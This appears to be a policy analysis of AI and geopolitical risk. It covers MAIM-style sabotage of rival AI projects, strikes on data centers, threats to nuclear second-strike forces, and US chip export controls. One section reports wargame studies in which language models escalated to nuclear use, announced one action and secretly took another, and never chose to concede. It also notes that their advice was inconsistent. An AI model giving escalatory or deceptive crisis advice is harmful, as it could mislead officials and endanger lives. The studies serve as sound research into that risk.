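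The record up to December 2026 mostly supports the gradual view. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. But all of this progress depended on human researchers, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI research no longer needed them.

### Who would attack, and when

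Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Without addressing when AGI might arrive, they developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure to attack and used it to analyze three scenarios. Research on preventive war usually considers how far and how fast power will shift, how long the shift will last, how hostile the rival seems, and whether an attack would succeed with tolerable consequences.

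*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. An earlier version reached the same conclusions but described its subject as preventive war rather than preventive attack.

The commitment problem suggests that the period after an American AGI breakthrough could be more dangerous than the period before it, and that the attacker might be the United States. Before anyone has AGI, a government would be starting a war over a guess about what the technology could do. A state that already has it knows what it would lose if a rival caught up, and may have new weapons that make an attack easier.

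The early nuclear age offers some reassurance that fear of a rival's progress need not lead to an attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb, although some military officers favored doing so. In 1963 and 1964, American officials also considered destroying China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Governments have been less restrained toward weaker countries such as Iraq and Iran, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

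In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the RAND study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts who persuade officials that AI will transform the world could therefore make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet would leave officials unprepared. Mazarr writes that, for now, most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching.

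### How MAIM would work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that the temptation to attack could create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they assume that no great power would let a rival complete an AI project that threatened its survival. They argue that neither side would dare try for dominance, because each could sabotage the other's project.

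The sabotage would escalate in steps, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes as giving the other side chances to back down. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California organization that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The steps would run roughly as follows:

1. A government spies on the rival's developers to find out how close they are.
2. It covertly damages the project, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse for no obvious reason.
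3. It launches open cyberattacks, perhaps on the systems that power and cool the data centers.
4. It destroys data centers with missiles, drones or bombs.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would have states begin serious sabotage when a rival starts an intelligence recursion. They also want governments to discuss their thresholds in advance, allow inspections, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening data centers so heavily that a rival sees it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

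MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. But MAIM threatens to attack a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In Mazarr's view, the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM inverts that condition. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They add that the victim need not know who sabotaged its project, because the expectation of sabotage is what discourages the project.

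### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM works only if each government can tell when the other is approaching superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is much harder than the proposal assumes. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and each government would have reason to spread false information about its progress.

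A government that overlooks a breakthrough may lose its chance to respond, while one that mistakes a national cloud-computing program for a superintelligence project may start a needless war. Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 projects were real bids, an agency that flagged 90% of those and 10% of the ordinary projects would issue 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

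Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would face this uncertainty with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government must be able to see a particular project before it can threaten sabotage over it, but it would need the inspections to see it. The government could instead threaten something else until the rival admits inspectors, but that would amount to blackmail. Spying is also provocative, because an agency that breaks into a laboratory to monitor a model can steal it.

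### Where to draw the line

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, the automation of AI research happens gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they can greatly improve a finished model by giving it better tools.

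The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose sharply during 2026, but automated research did not begin in any particular month. A Chinese intelligence officer reading the company's figures would have struggled to say what share should trigger an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that thousands of AI systems doing research with no people involved would be a clear enough threshold. They expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

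That example also points to a problem for MAIM. The United States made the same kind of threat in its 2018 nuclear policy, and Wildeford and Delaney cite it as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If vague nuclear threats deter attacks on the power grid, they could also deter attacks on data centers.

### What an attack could achieve

Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize how few places can do the most advanced work. A frontier data center costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is hard to build underground. The supply of advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years.

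Whether a strike on a rival's AI program would work may depend on its timing. Training a frontier model takes a large concentration of chips, so a few strikes could interrupt it. Once the model exists, its owner can copy the weights to any suitable data center, and an attacker would have to find every copy. An attack would therefore be most effective before training ends, when the attacker has the least evidence of what the model will be able to do.

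Covert sabotage would probably only delay AI development. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model's performance throughout training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both down. No kind of sabotage had yet stopped AI development in the small number of exercises discussed in one essay.

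The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a state from pursuing its project. The state would lose the project whether it gave it up or a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. To deter a determined state, a rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on other targets, and that makes a wider war more likely. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence in time might be able to block the attack, which gives states a reason to move faster and more secretly.

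Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state continues its AI project. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centers, and it might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. They are also right that sabotage and preventive war would tempt governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but that doesn't mean announcing the threat would make an attack less likely.

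Some of MAIM's critics would instead make AI systems harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its data centers, keep up with its rivals, and pledge not to attack their AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the country to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI might do, without trying to win the race or slow it. This addresses the commitment problem because a state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less to lose by waiting, and so less reason to attack first. But a concealed and fortified data center looks much the same whether its owner wants to survive an attack or to complete a bid for dominance undisturbed.

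### A proposal to prepare for strikes on China

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommended that the United States be ready to copy or steal the technology if China developed it first, and he called for talks with China about AGI.

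Press coverage focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted Stokes's suggestion that a country behind in the race could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quoted Stokes's description of missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

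The coverage was right that Stokes wanted officials to consider attacks, including attacks before China had AGI. At an online event on September 3, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack. But planning for an attack is different from recommending one. The report also considers a world in which AGI exists or is imminent without predicting that this will happen, though both articles presented it as assuming that AGI is inevitable. The headlines understated the difficulty as well, since the report accepts that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, in which case officials might not know when to act.

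*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It pointed to CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell's later White House job and warned that some of the report's ideas could become official policy. An angry editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Still, an exercise meant to help Washington make careful decisions could look to Beijing like preparation for war, and might persuade Chinese officials to move their most advanced work somewhere harder to find.

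### Iran's attacks on data centers

Data centers have already been targeted in war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in response to Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign against Iran. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

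Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* differs slightly, reporting that Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a downed drone damaged the one in Bahrain. The two accounts are compatible if Iran aimed at the Bahrain site and defenders shot the drone down nearby. The attacks caused regional outages. TechRadar says they also put some American warfighting capabilities out of action, but gives no details.

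About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It also threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but did not attack it.

The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centers are vulnerable. Cheap drones caused serious damage, and fire-suppression systems added to it. But Iran was already at war and attacked commercial facilities in neighboring countries, so these were not preventive attacks on a frontier AI project. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Bombing one would mean attacking the homeland of a nuclear power. *Data Center Warfare* also warns that a large share of a country's economy could come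 to depend on a few dozen huge sites, which would make them more tempting targets.

### Why Taiwan raises the stakes

The most exposed part of the American AI industry is its supply of chips from Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its plants are on the island, about 100 miles from the Chinese mainland. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, but not nearly enough to replace the output of its Taiwanese plants.

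China could halt production at these plants with a naval blockade instead of bombing them, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and chipmaking depends on a steady supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts. A blockade could therefore cause the interruption of chip supplies that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, with no attack on American soil. American developers could keep using the chips they already had, but they would struggle to expand.

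A blockade would also hurt China, because its companies buy chips from Taiwan and its economy depends on trade by sea. Some Taiwanese officials have called the chip industry a "silicon shield" for this reason. That protection weakens as the United States cuts China off from the best chips, because Beijing would lose less by stopping production of chips it could not buy, and doing so could slow its rival considerably. China could not easily seize the plants and run them itself, since they rely on equipment and maintenance from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, but it would only need to shut them down if its aim were to stop an American breakthrough.

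The United States also has reason to worry that China might act early. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) describes China as increasing pressure on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines while the war with Iran uses up American munitions. If Beijing expected the United States to rebuild its stocks and extend its lead in AI, the commitment problem would give it a reason to act before that happened. Little public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders see AI as a reason to act early, and they would have to weigh any gain from doing so against the risk of nuclear war.

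AI could make a war over Taiwan more dangerous even if it played no part in starting it. China might impose a blockade purely to gain control of the island, but that would still cut off most of the chips American developers need. American leaders would then have to decide whether they faced a territorial dispute or an attempt to defeat them permanently in AI. If they concluded it was the latter, they would be willing to risk much more.

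## Pressure on nuclear deterrence

The risk of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason for the United States and China not to fight over Taiwan or bomb each other's data centers. AI could weaken that restraint if it gave one country a way to escape retaliation, or if leaders merely believed that it had.

### Why retaliation keeps rivals cautious

When two rivals could each retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), striking first would be suicidal, as the researcher Nikita Lalwani explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The number of warheads a country has matters less than how many would survive an attack. The United States, Russia and China spread their warheads among submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft so that an attacker would have to defeat all three.

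In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a country devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Such conflicts can still happen, and they are more dangerous when both sides care intensely about the stakes, as they might over Taiwan.

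Lalwani said in an interview with Rodriguez that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying its arsenal, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or shooting down its missiles.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because they can hide in the open ocean for months. To track one, a navy needs sensors that pick up faint traces, such as engine noise or a small disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. It also needs software that can tell these traces from the signals of whales, waves and merchant ships, and AI helps most with this task. The Chinese military has shown interest in the problem by requesting sonar-recognition software and maps of ocean noise.

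Submarine tracking has to be almost continuous. Half an hour after its last detection, a submarine moving at a slow five knots could be anywhere within about 67 square kilometers. After six hours, the area is almost 10,000 square kilometers.

No public evidence suggests that any country can track all of a major rival's submarines at once. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI center, warns that an AI system that could reliably find submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

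Navies have adapted to better detection before. American microphones on the seabed tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, until the Soviets learned from spies how noisy their submarines were and built quieter ones. Navies can also use decoys or keep submarines in protected waters near home. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies could not follow. A breakthrough in detection would threaten Britain most, because all of its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

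### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on vehicles that can leave their bases in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that the United States, Britain and France do not. Better tracking on land would therefore mostly threaten Russia and China. To destroy the launchers, an attacker would need frequent images of huge areas, including radar images that show the ground at night and through cloud, as well as software to find the launchers in those images and weapons that arrive before the launchers move. AI can examine far more images than human analysts could in the time available.

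In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and analysts outside government have used commercial satellite photographs to find North Korean missile bases. But finding a base is much easier than tracking every launcher that leaves it.

The defender can use tunnels, decoys and jamming, and can move its launchers along random routes that no amount of intelligence would let an attacker predict. However, sending launchers out of their bases in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack.

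### Improving missile defense

A missile defense has to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, and hit objects moving at several kilometers per second. AI could improve tracking and assign interceptors to targets, but it can't make up for a shortage of interceptors. The United States has long had 44 designed to stop intercontinental missiles, based in Alaska and California, and they have hit their targets in just over half of tests. President Trump's proposed Golden Dome would add many more, including some in space.

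An imperfect missile defense is more useful to a country that strikes first, because it has fewer missiles to stop. This is why pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, treats better defense as a way to compensate for an imperfect first strike. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival can intercept 80% of the warheads it launches. If the country launches all 300, 60 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 95% of the warheads, only 15 remain and three get through. Three warheads could still kill millions of people, so striking first would be a terrible gamble, but the country could no longer be sure that its rival wouldn't take it.

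The obvious way to counter missile defenses is to build more warheads and decoys. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Missiles can also change direction in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defenses altogether. Fearon adds that a state facing a near-perfect shield might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. This would preserve its ability to retaliate, but hidden bombs abroad would be harder to guard and control than missiles at home.

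### Attacking command networks

An attacker could instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. It would need detailed knowledge of the command network, a way into computers with no internet connection, and confidence that no backup would work. OpenAI's models have broken into UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, but there is no public evidence that AI has broken into a nuclear command system. Isolation from the internet makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

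Fearon argues that cutting communications would disarm a country only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact. Stricter isolation and paper tables of random codes would make the communications network harder to penetrate.

Countries can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. Each British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, though accounts of it are incomplete and conflicting. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the launch order. Such backups reduce the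 incentive to attack a country's leaders, but they also make an unauthorized or mistaken launch easier.

New technology may create more ways into nuclear command networks. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear command into a wider AI-supported system linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Many radars and satellites also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country that lost them in a conventional war might think a nuclear attack was about to follow.

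### Less time to decide

A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. After officers detect and assess it, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before it lands. AI could process the warning faster, but it could also speed up the surrounding war, leaving leaders with more to interpret at once. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that commanders will choose from options generated by algorithms and overlook more creative solutions (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

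Automated warnings have been wrong before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors.

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains how modern AI could repeat the error. Developers would have to train the system on simulated data because no records of large nuclear attacks exist. An enemy could also feed it false signals. Officers who trusted the software might stop looking for its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias, and a government confident in the software might employ fewer officers to check it.

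Leaders can avoid much of this danger by waiting. A country whose submarines can still retaliate after an attack does not need to launch immediately, so how long its leaders can wait depends largely on how safe its forces are.

### Whether countermeasures would be enough

Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. To escape retaliation, its owner would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly at almost the same moment, in an operation nobody could rehearse. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer once the defender adds enough decoys.

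A simple calculation supports the point about complexity. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each target, and the chances are independent, it has a 60% chance of destroying all of ten submarines (0.95¹⁰) but only a 0.6% chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 110 targets, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each one. Assuming independence favors the defender, though, because a method that finds one submarine may find the rest.

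The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that countermeasures have worked because technology moved slowly enough for rivals to adapt. It imagines the United States acquiring modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their nuclear forces, and the Soviets might have attacked first to prevent such a strike. AI could create a similar gap if it produced decades of progress in a few years. But the attacker would have to test and manufacture its new sensors and weapons, which would give the defender time to respond.

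Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not believe it. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do. Miles Brundage adds that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces.

The effect of such a belief can be put in a formula. A leader who receives a warning has a reason to launch immediately if:

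q(1 − s) > k(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that the attack is real, s is the chance that enough weapons would survive if the leader waited, and k is how many times worse it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake than to lose the ability to retaliate. Suppose k is 10. A leader who thinks s is 0.9 should wait unless the warning is more than 99% certain. If the leader comes to believe s is only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 92%. A false alarm that seemed 95% certain would then lead to a launch, even if the weapons would have survived an attack.

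Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could be dangerous and that a race to restore retaliatory forces would carry its own risks. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take more risks with AI, such as automating their response. China's position is therefore important, because China has fewer warheads than the United States and depends partly on mobile launchers.

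### How AI could steady deterrence

AI could also make retaliatory forces safer. It could plan less predictable submarine patrols, control realistic decoys, and find flaws in command networks before an enemy does. A warning system that compared satellite, radar and other data might have recognized the 1983 alarm as false within seconds. Fearon suggests that cyberattacks might also help, because a government that suspects its systems have been compromised will be less confident about starting a complex operation.

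Horowitz thinks the effect may change over time. People often trust a new technology too much during a period of hype, and it may later become more reliable than they believe. Armed forces are usually cautious about changing nuclear systems, and knowing AI's flaws could make them more cautious.

Some improvements in a country's warning systems can threaten its rival. For example, ocean sensors that detect approaching enemy submarines also help the country sink them. Decoys and stronger command networks are less threatening, because they help a country survive an attack without making its rival easier to disarm.

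### Language models in simulated crises

Officials are starting to use language models for analysis and planning, so researchers have tested what the models recommend in a crisis. In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear attack.

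Newer models have escalated further in some games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

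AI models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. In crises, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though the models chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%.

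Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. A 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of such games. Payne's players also had to win a contest, and each aggressive move could provoke another.

Small changes to the setup can alter the results considerably. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch at an opponent that could not retaliate, which tests moral restraint rather than deterrence. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs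 in English and 17% in Japanese. Four other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario.

Simple instructions can also make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. But a model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions.

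Few studies compare models with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution ran a game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan, first with national security experts and then with three older OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The models also failed to reproduce differences between people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

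CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used only human players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. Some knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI, and others did not. This knowledge made no significant difference to their first response to the crisis, but the experiment had so few players that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most players first responded by combining diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

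| Experiment | Players | Size | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models | 10 runs per setup | Eight countries over 14 days |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 small model | 10 runs per setup | The same game, neutral start only |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams; 3 models | 80 simulated games per setup | US–China crisis, no nuclear options |
| CSIS | 29 experienced people | Two exercises, three rounds each | Rival with nuclear weapons |
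| Payne | 3 models | 21 games, 329 turns | Two nuclear powers |
| Touchent | 9 models | 30 runs per condition | Opponent unable to retaliate |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models | 380,560 answers | Single multiple-choice decisions |

These games are most useful as warnings about taking advice from models. An official who asks a model once may get a recommendation that the model would not give again, or one that depends on the language or the wording of a deadline. The games can't predict what a president would do, because models don't fear death or answer to voters, and human players know that nobody will die. Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons may reflect their lack of fear, but also that human restraint since 1945 may owe more to luck than people assume. All the models tested are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

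### Pledges of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea have not. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may refer to standing orders rather than to a computer.

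Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over the actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use, wording that extends to warning and analysis. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Pakistan joined neither statement. The looser understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 did not settle these differences.

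None of these pledges keeps AI out of the systems that advise leaders. Kimball adds that governments have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop" and no way to hold each other to the principle. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably count as a human in the loop, and a foreign government could not tell whether the officer had exercised any judgment.

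## Control of chips and computing power

Computing power is the part of AI that one government can most easily deny another, because advanced chips are physical objects made in very few factories. The United States has tried to keep the best chips from China since October 2022. China has responded by restricting its own exports and trying to make more chips at home.

### Why so few can build frontier models

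The compute used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, a developer needs about 74 times as much compute after three years to stay at the frontier.

Few organizations can pay for the computing power that advanced AI requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from these companies, so a newcomer needs either a great deal of money or a large cloud company as a partner.

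### From lithography to electricity

Making a chip begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows the finest patterns. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China, so Chinese factories have to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects.

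TSMC in Taiwan then fabricates more than 90% of advanced AI chips. The leading Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. SMIC can make up for this with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is:

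yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. If D were 0.2, for illustration, 26% of 665-square-millimeter chips would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimeter chips. Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in its main AI chip by about this much in 2026, probably to get more working chips from SMIC.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it from waiting for data. South Korea dominates HBM production. An unsigned chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, gives SK Hynix about 57–62% of the market and Samsung about 22%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and the delicate work of joining it to the processor, rather than the processors themselves, limited the world's output of AI chips in 2025.

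Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of these chips end up in American data centers. The largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has a clear advantage only in electricity.

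### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimated these shares in October 2026 from customs records and production data. The shares count chips by location, so China's excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Thailand. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that data on Chinese computing systems give only a lower bound, because much of the country's infrastructure is hidden from outsiders.

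Production is even more lopsided. The table compares Epoch's estimates for 2026, using the Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, as the unit.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power of each chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks it could be 6% at most. Memory is the main obstacle. Many of Huawei's 2026 chips use memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, or a slower kind that China can already make in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

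These figures compare theoretical processing power. Huawei's software is less mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider for training. It may be narrower for running finished models, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. At the prices Epoch assumes, Huawei's best 2026 chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

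The controls have changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM and put 140 more organizations on a trade blacklist |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits for most of the world but never came into force in practice |
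| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again, then asked for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Approved sales of the more powerful H200 under license |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, said the early rules targeted chips "critical for military advantage." The Straits Times reports that at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. But the same chips also run hospital software and shopping sites, so any limit strict enough to affect the military would also affect the whole economy.

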